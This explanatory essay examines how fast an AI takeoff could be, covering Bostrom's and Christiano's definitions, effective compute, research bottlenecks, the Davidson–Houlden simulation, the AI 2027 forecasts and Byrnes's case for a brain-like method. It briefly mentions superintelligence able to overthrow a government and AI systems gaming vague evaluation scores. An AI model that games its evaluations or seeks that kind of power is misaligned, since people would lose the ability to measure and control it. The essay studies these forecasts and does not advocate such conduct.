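# AI takeoff speed: are current methods inefficient enough to allow fast gains?

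## What takeoff speed, inefficiency and bottlenecks mean

"Takeoff" is the hypothetical period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether it would last months or decades, and much of the disagreement is about how inefficient current methods are. If a better method could produce the same model with a thousandth of the computing power developers now use, AI systems doing research might find it and make large gains on existing hardware. The gains would come more slowly if little inefficiency remains, or if there are bottlenecks to removing it, meaning that it takes chips, data and waiting time that better ideas can't replace.

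The mathematician I. J. Good made an early argument for a rapid takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes the neural networks of 2026 fairly well.

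Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no timescale for it. Each redesign might take a week or twenty years, and later redesigns might yield less than earlier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later restated the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its existing gains to improve itself further. He listed this as an open problem.

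The question is still open, though people now predict dates. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were "a couple of months away", and that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported that forecast and doubted it, partly because recent gains cluster in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A month before Patel's forecast, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, had answered "Not yet" when considering whether AI can automate AI research.

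### Definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), timed takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. On Bostrom's scale, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also proposed a simple equation:

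rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A method full of easily removable waste has low recalcitrance, so the same effort produces more improvement. Suppose the AI supplies the effort, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is linear. Most of the modern dispute is about which of these cases, or what mixture, is closer to the truth.

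Bostrom's measure of takeoff speed is hard to apply in practice. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, points out that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the usual starting point) and "superintelligence" are both imprecise terms. People who forecast AGI within a year or two often have a less demanding definition of it in mind, so they start measuring early and their takeoff looks long.

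In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed in terms of economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it.

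In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output would double in four years before a year in which it grows by 100 percent. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, some six times the modern rate of roughly 3 percent, at which doubling takes about 23 years.

Its pattern of acceleration, however, is ordinary. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same test to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. It checked whether each doubling came after one that had taken no more than four times as long, and found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The older exception coincides with the start of agriculture, and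 the records for it are sparse. Christiano's test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, so a world could pass it and still change faster than any society has ever had to cope with.

This mismatch has caused confusion. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the terms "slow" and "fast" have led people to argue past each other for years, and warns that policymakers will hear "slow" as "far off". It suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The complaint is fair because speed and smoothness are different properties. Capability might rise without a single jump and still complete the takeoff in three months, or it might jump once and then improve slowly for a decade.

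Cotra's own measure of takeoff speed is progress in physical technology. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On a classic fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while little changes outside the laboratory, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI still improves AI, but the loop must also include machines that do the physical work behind AI, and the world becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most skeptics of AI risk expect no takeoff at all, and think AI would modestly speed up research or merely keep it from stagnating.

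A six-month takeoff is therefore "moderate" by Bostrom's definition, "fast" in most current debates, and either fast or slow by Christiano's definition, depending on how the economy grew beforehand. For AI research alone, a coarse split works better, with "fast" meaning months or less and "gradual" meaning years or decades.

### Scaling, software progress and effective compute

"Compute" is the amount of calculation used for a task, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers train a model by using a vast body of data to adjust its internal numbers. For years, the most dependable way to get a more capable model has been to use more compute in training, which is called scaling. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models than for the one before, until GPT-5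 broke the pattern.

The other route is software progress, which includes any improvement in algorithms, data or training technique that gives the same capability with less compute. Examples include better filtering of training data and the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took the same amount of training compute.

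Ho measures such improvements against scaling. The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability. Multiply it by the physical compute and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × accumulated compute efficiency gain

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with one unit of compute. Its researchers then find a method that needs a third of the compute for the same result, and the laboratory trains a new model with this method on 4 times as many chips for the same length of time. This gives it 12 times the effective compute, because it uses four units and each does the work of three under the old method. The new model should be about as capable as one that the old method would have produced on 12 times the chips.

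Because the two factors multiply, their product can grow even if only one of them does. A software intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which AI progress accelerates and sustains itself through software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. Assuming a fixed stock isolates the effect of software. In reality, the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

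The formula assumes that an improvement gives the same gain at every size of training run. Some improvements may give a gain of 3 times on a small run and far more on a large one, in which case the 3 from a small test can't be used in the calculation above. The formula can also mislead when applied to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute. The apparent gain of more than thirty times depends on the larger model already existing. As Ho notes, distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but not a higher one.

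Inefficiency here is the gap between the compute that current methods use and the minimum needed for the same result. Nobody knows that minimum, so people often use the human brain as a reference point. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that developers will first reach top-human-level AI with about 10²⁹ FLOP of training. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴, which is five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that AI training may eventually become another seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. Both FLOP figures are rough.

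A large gap also doesn't determine how fast takeoff would be. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency now improves about 10-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold. If the rate stayed constant, closing a gap of five orders of magnitude would take five years at 10-fold, about three at 50-fold and nearly seventeen at 2-fold. The case for a fast takeoff depends on automated research closing the gap much faster than that.

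### Three uses of compute

AI labs use compute in three ways that matter here. Training compute goes into the main model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, including the trial runs engineers do before a large training run. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or work as AI researchers.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10 percent, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and producing synthetic training data. The press reports behind Epoch AI's analysis listed $3 billion of OpenAI's 2024 spending as "training compute", six times the estimate for final runs, so a budget line labeled "training" can consist mostly of other work. The same reports put inference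 at $1.8 billion. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimated $4.1 billion for research and training together and $2.7 billion for inference. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

Automated research might divide the budget differently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers, compared with 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent for synthetic data.

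People who argue over whether "compute is the bottleneck" may mean different kinds of compute. Some may mean training compute, because the best ideas help only in larger training runs, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips cannot make its runs much larger. Others may mean experiment compute, because the laboratory has more ideas than it can test. A shortage of the third kind, inference compute, would limit how many AI researchers can run at once and how fast they think. This shortage looks the least severe, since Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the current buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. We can't infer much about one kind of compute from evidence that another is plentiful.

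### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output no matter how much the other inputs grow. For example, a finished AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging ran short in 2025 while logic dies did not, so more logic dies would not have yielded more chips.

Research can jam in the same way. Imagine a laboratory whose staff can design 100 experiments a month and whose chips can run 20. If the two inputs cannot replace each other at all, output is simply the smaller number:

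experiments completed = min(designed, runnable) = min(100, 20) = 20

If the laboratory gets ten times the research labor, it designs 1,000 experiments but still completes only 20. Real laboratories have some slack, because better researchers might pick a more informative 20 or find a way to learn the same thing from smaller runs. Economists describe that slack with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is near 0, labor can hardly replace compute, and the scarce input limits progress. At higher values, abundant labor makes up for much of the missing compute. Much of the dispute over takeoff is about the value of σ, which nobody has measured well.

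Time and organization could also limit progress, as well as chips. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might be held up by the need to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Once a laboratory relieves one shortage, output rises until another input limits it. A claim that progress "will hit a bottleneck" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which input will be the limit and how much progress is possible before reaching it.

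### The three positions

Those who expect fast growth from self-improving software think AI systems that do AI research would build better successors quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating on existing chips. Those who expect a sudden jump think present models learn very inefficiently, and that a far more efficient method, once found, would need little further work or compute to become superhuman. Those who expect gradual growth think the need for experiments, large training runs, data and factories would limit the pace, however many AI systems were doing research.

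Researchers disagree about what drove past software progress. Some see a stream of new discoveries, while others see mainly better data and a few ideas whose benefits grew with scale. They also disagree about whether the largest efficiency gains appear only when training runs get bigger, and about how far extra research labor can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Some expect useful training data to run short, while others expect AI systems to generate what they need. And they disagree about whether each improvement will enable enough further improvement to sustain progress, or whether ideas will get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

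## The case for fast growth: AI that improves its own software

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems that can do all of AI research might find enough software improvements to produce far better systems within months, on existing chips. If so, the years it takes to build chip factories, a common objection to a rapid takeoff, might not limit how fast AI improves itself at first.

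### The feedback loop

In a laboratory that had handed its research over to AI, the AI systems would choose the questions, design and run the experiments, and train the next model. If the laboratory's stock of chips were fixed, the amount of research it got done would depend on its software.

Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If those researchers find a way to run the same model with half the compute, the laboratory has 20,000 of them. If they find a way to train models with half the compute, it can put the savings into a better model, which makes its researchers smarter. In both cases the laboratory does more research the next month, and some of that research yields further improvements, all on the same chips.

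Diminishing returns counteract this feedback loop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the one before. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether the available workforce grows faster than the work needed for the next improvement. Eth and Davidson concluded from historical data on software progress and researcher numbers that the workforce would probably grow faster.

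They also looked at two practical obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the laboratory can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. They argue that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a laboratory could use some of its gains to run more experiments on the same chips and shorten its training runs. They expect these obstacles to slow the loop but not necessarily stop it, though critics doubt that clever researchers can make up for such a large shortage of compute for experiments.

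### Why the threshold is 1

Which of the two forces is stronger depends on the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative research effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling did. The workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so the time needed changes by 2^(1/r) divided by 2:

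time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double, and every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. Here is what happens if the first one takes six months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
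| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | about 3 years |
| 1 | equally long | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 500 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so takeoff would be fast at r = 2, but at r = 0.5 it would not happen within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

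The top row also shows where the simplest model breaks down. When r is 2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. Software would then be infinitely efficient, which is impossible, so some other limit must end the growth. Training time would already matter by the fourth doubling, which would take about two months, because training a leading model takes about three. A more basic limit is that any task needs some minimum amount of calculation.

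An r below 1 doesn't rule out fast progress either. Handing research over to AI could multiply the speed of research right away, and r only determines whether the pace then rises or falls. A laboratory that starts working ten times as fast could still make far more progress than usual that year, even if it then slows down.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how remarkable. They began at the point where AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the research labor. They then held compute fixed and simulated what happens to software, using four uncertain inputs:

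| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labor doubles (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that 900 times the labor would make software progress only 8 times as fast, because extra researchers get in each other's way and all share the same experiment compute. They drew on several higher estimates. Five AI researchers, when asked directly, gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times. When the same five estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic formula gave 15, the product of 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 for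 their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

The last input, p, makes their loop gentler than the simplest model. There, twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month. With p at 0.3 they speed progress up by a factor of only 1.23. The formula for the time each doubling takes becomes:

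time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The threshold is still 1, but when r is 2, each doubling now takes 0.90 times as long as the last instead of 0.71 times. When r is below 1, progress also slows more gently.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit, which is roughly two of the median eleven orders of magnitude. So the middle of their range is a sharp jump in speed, a fairly short period of acceleration and then a long slowdown.

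They drew the inputs at random from these ranges, ran the loop one doubling at a time, and repeated this to see how often each outcome occurred. They assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes about eleven days.

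In 57 percent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 41 percent it happened within four months. At least ten years of progress happened within a year in 18 percent of runs, and within four months in 12 percent. The paper advises taking at most one significant figure seriously, so its headline results for progress within a year are about 60 percent for three years' worth and 20 percent for ten.

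"Three years" means three years of progress at the recent rate, from chips and software combined. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so the simulated laboratory would have to achieve about a thousandfold increase without any new chips.

The 60 percent figure depends less on the feedback loop than it may seem. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. A laboratory that starts at six times the old speed and stays there will get that result without any acceleration. Under their distribution, which gives every doubling between 2 and 32 the same probability, the chance of an initial speed-up of at least six is also about 60 percent. The match is partly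 luck, because some slower starts accelerate enough to reach three years of progress, while diminishing returns keep some faster ones from reaching it. Still, someone who doubts the 60 percent should probably question the initial speed-up before questioning r.

Two variations gave similar results for three years of progress. In one, the laboratory had to use part of each gain for shorter training runs, and the probabilities hardly changed. In the other, AI took over research gradually across five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, but this version also used higher returns and more room for improvement because the simulation began earlier. In reply to a reader, Davidson explained that gradual automation with the original inputs would make takeoff slower.

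### How much of the simulation is guesswork

After Davidson posted the work on a discussion forum, one reader objected that it looked far more rigorous than its evidence allowed. The reader asked why the estimate that better learning algorithms could improve on the brain's by "3-30x" shouldn't be 300 or 3 million instead. The reader worried that, with so little to constrain the inputs, the formal model and percentages would lead people to think they had learned more about takeoff than they had.

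Davidson conceded much of this, calling the estimate "especially ungrounded" and saying that the true uncertainty about the limits of software was much wider than the simulation's range. A description of the paper had said it showed "exactly" how big the explosion would be, and Davidson removed that word. But Davidson defended the use of a formal model, which takes only four lines of code and lets other people put in their own numbers. A vaguer argument would rest on the same guesses and make them harder to see.

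Another exchange on the forum showed which results the guesses affect. A reader pointed out that the paper's list of possible gains beyond the brain added up to more than the paper had stated, and questioned whether its cap was too low. Davidson reran the simulation with the cap raised from ten orders of magnitude to sixteen. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 15 percent. The chance of fifteen years of progress in four months rose from roughly zero to about 10 percent.

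The objection is therefore right about the extreme outcomes. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress won't be 30 times as fast as now without "a major paradigm shift", but they capped every run at 16 years' worth of progress, so no run could have produced a different result. The three-year result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where the cap is set. However, much of the evidence for the initial speed-up it relies on is guesses by people who work in the field.

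The model may also be wrong about what smarter researchers can do. It converts every gain in intelligence into an equivalent number of extra copies. One forum reader doubted this was possible, because perhaps no number of ordinary researchers working in parallel could match a month's work by a far more intelligent one. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter systems rather than additional ones, and had tried to account for this by extrapolating from productivity differences among humans. Nobody has data on researchers outside the human range, so the extrapolation might be too low or too high.

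### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster takeoff as a month-by-month story. Its *Takeoff Forecast*, which gives the calculations behind the story, divides the takeoff into four milestones. A superhuman coder does the programming work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the best human researcher's whole job. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best humans at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better at every cognitive task.

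For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed them up. If humans would need ten years to cross a gap and AI makes research 20 times as fast, crossing it takes six months. This approach relies less on r than Davidson and Houlden's does, but it requires guessing how long humans would take to invent something that doesn't exist.

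It also requires an estimate of the speed-up at each stage, and the speed-ups differ enormously between stages. According to Forethought, AI 2027's figures are 5 times for the superhuman coder and 417 times for the superhuman researcher. Both can write excellent code, but the researcher also has research judgment, the ability to pick good questions and informative experiments. Most of the forecast speed-up therefore comes from a skill that is hard to measure. Forethought's own simulation gives only about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

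The AI 2027 scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. When AI Futures Project published it, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year for advanced AI, though its members' median estimates were somewhat later. The group's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the years leading up to it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

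By November 2026 the group's forecast was back near its original date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an outside assessment of Anthropic, which they estimated implied that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by that date below 4 percent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

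These revisions mostly change when the group expects takeoff to start. It has consistently expected takeoff to be quick once research is automated, and the latest dates leave only months between the two milestones. But a model that assigned a probability of under 4 percent to something that then happened was missing something important, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly conclude what. For the new forecast, they adjusted that model to match the assessment of Anthropic and also used simpler methods to extrapolate several recent trends. Most of these extrapolations point to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The Anthropic assessment still influenced them more than any other piece of evidence.

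Others have moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, who in 2018 proposed the definition of "slow" takeoff based on economic growth, now gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates go in the right direction but may be too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

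In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil described the fast view as a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and data. He gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave it more than 50 percent. Erdil argued that the evidence was too thin to justify high confidence, but he did not claim to have shown that the loop would fail. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

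### The argument from mathematics

Patel's forecast that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly months, rests on a different argument, which starts with mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours.

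The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without new ideas. AI laboratories, by contrast, will use a training recipe that produces a better model even if nobody can explain why it works. Trying thousands of possible recipes takes great persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields, and AI has already overtaken people at that kind of work in mathematics.

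Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers already knew that attention, a technique that lets a network draw on any part of its input directly, could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. On this account, all the parts already existed, and a tireless researcher who had read everything could have put them together.

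The history fits up to a point, since researchers were adding attention to older network designs by 2014. But the argument, which Douglas has yet to publish in full, uses hindsight to pick out the right combination. Someone in 2015 would have had to train networks to compare a great many plausible combinations, and small tests might not have shown which was best. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss evidence that the transformer's advantage appears only at large scale. A laboratory with many AI researchers but small experiment budgets could have had the idea, tried it and dropped it.

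Even if Douglas is right, the example is better evidence for a burst of progress than for a lasting explosion. The first capable AI researchers would have many overlooked combinations to find. Once they had found most of them, the pace would depend on how quickly new ideas created new combinations, which is the question about r again.

The comparison with mathematics has a similar gap. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty using little computing power, but testing a training method requires a training run, which takes chips and time. Choosing what to measure is also a problem. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the critic Cindy Wu argues that turning vague goals into scores that AI can't game is most of the work of building general AI, and that Patel skips over it.

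Patel replies that good scores already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which developers can measure automatically. Others include how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements found on narrow tests tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer to beat translation records, and it also proved good at generating text and images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

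These are real cases of narrow work leading to broad gains, though people remember them because they succeeded. Plenty of methods raise a score on one benchmark and do nothing elsewhere, and in 2017 nobody could tell from a better translation score whether a method would help with other tasks. Text prediction is the stronger example because developers have years of evidence that it improves along with general ability. The other tests would be much harder to game, but each gives feedback slowly or only once a system is already very capable.

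If the argument holds, Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance of three years' progress in one year and about a 20 percent chance of ten years' progress, so Patel's prediction falls between the two.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, agrees with much of the premise but rejects the conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. That would make it far easier to try out ideas, and good ideas would become scarcer and more valuable than the skill of implementing them. He doesn't think the resulting models would be "dramatically different in nature".

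## The case for a sudden jump: a far more efficient way to learn

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, shares Lambert's doubt that language models will become superintelligent. But in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a different kind of AI will, and very quickly. He expects someone to discover a more brain-like way of learning that would need very little compute. A small team could then go from an obscure research project to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run.

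Byrnes expects what Bostrom calls recalcitrance to be low once researchers have the right method. Humans could then make the remaining progress without help from AI, so his argument doesn't depend on the feedback loop.

### Why Byrnes expects a new method

The main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeating units that together form a general learning algorithm and start out nearly blank. The same design lets people see, talk, run companies and build rockets, though it evolved on the African savannah and few evolutionary changes separate it from the chimpanzee cortex. Nobody knows how it works, so there is at least one powerful way of learning that AI researchers don't have.

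On this view, language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early but leaves them with a ceiling near existing human knowledge, which developers then try to raise with more compute and engineering. In 2026, AI found mathematical proofs that nobody had known, which counts against this claim. But Byrnes's test is broader than mathematics. He asks whether an AI could found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

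A brain-like system couldn't use imitation as a shortcut. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive for most of its development. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, it would have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would then remain, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. In 2025 he thought the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away.

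Yudkowsky has made even stronger claims about how little hardware an intelligent system needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's guess that a superintelligence could fit human-level thinking onto a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Yudkowsky thought humans might manage it on a 1995 home computer, but only after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes doubts the guess about the 286 because the chip can use only 16 megabytes of memory.

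According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself rapidly because human brains are very inefficient at research and human institutions are even more inefficient. Byrnes thinks this focuses on too late a stage of AI development, because an AI that good at research would already have the general ability that matters.

### How the brain compares with a training run

The human brain gives a rough idea of how inefficient current training methods might be. The figures below compare a person's first thirty years with two large training runs.

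| | Person up to age 30 | Training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | about 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 500 |
| Energy | about 5.3 megawatt-hours | 310,000 megawatt-hours (Grok 4) | 60,000 |
| Text | about 330 million words | about 12 trillion words (Llama 3.1 405B) | 35,000 |

The compute figure is based on the assumption that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and lists it as the largest known training run.

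The figure for the brain is far less certain than the one for Grok 4. In a report that Byrnes draws on, Joe Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that each is equivalent to 1 to 100 FLOP. Over thirty years, that comes to 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok 4 may have used 5 to 50,000 times as much. Epoch AI had to extrapolate Grok 4's compute from details of its predecessor, but the error in that estimate is probably much smaller than the error in the brain's. Even when Epoch AI estimates a model's compute only from its benchmark scores, a cruder method, the average error is a factor of 2.2.

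The ratio also depends on the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that has 1.6 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so every 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times what a human brain uses by age thirty. That looks fairly close to the brain's total, but comparing efficiency means comparing the compute needed to reach the same capability, and nobody can say how this model's mix of strengths and weaknesses compares with a thirty-year-old's.

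Comparing the energy used by a brain and by AI training makes AI software look less efficient than it is. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. But part of that gap comes from hardware. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it gets about 100 times as many operations from each unit of energy as existing chips do, and no learning method could reproduce that advantage on those chips.

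Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B implies about 16 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 12 trillion words. The human figure assumes 30,000 words a day, heard or read. The ratio of the model's words to the person's would rise to about 100,000 at 10,000 words a day and fall to about 18,000 at 60,000. People also learn from sight, sound and touch, which supply far more raw data than words do. But people born blind reason about as well as anyone else, so the volume of visual data can't account for most of the gap.

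### Hardware overhang

A laboratory that needs 500 times as much compute normally has to wait for someone to build the chips. If it finds a method that is 500 times as efficient, it can get the same gain from the chips it already has. This situation, in which an efficient method can immediately use chips that companies built for inefficient ones, is called hardware overhang.

Suppose a new method could train a human-level AI with 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of work by H100s, a common AI chip, and cost $490 million. The new run would be 500 times smaller, so it would take about half a million chip-hours and cost around $1 million. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It could finish the run in 42 minutes if the work split perfectly among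 the chips. Real training never splits that well, but a run that took a hundred times as long would still finish in about three days.

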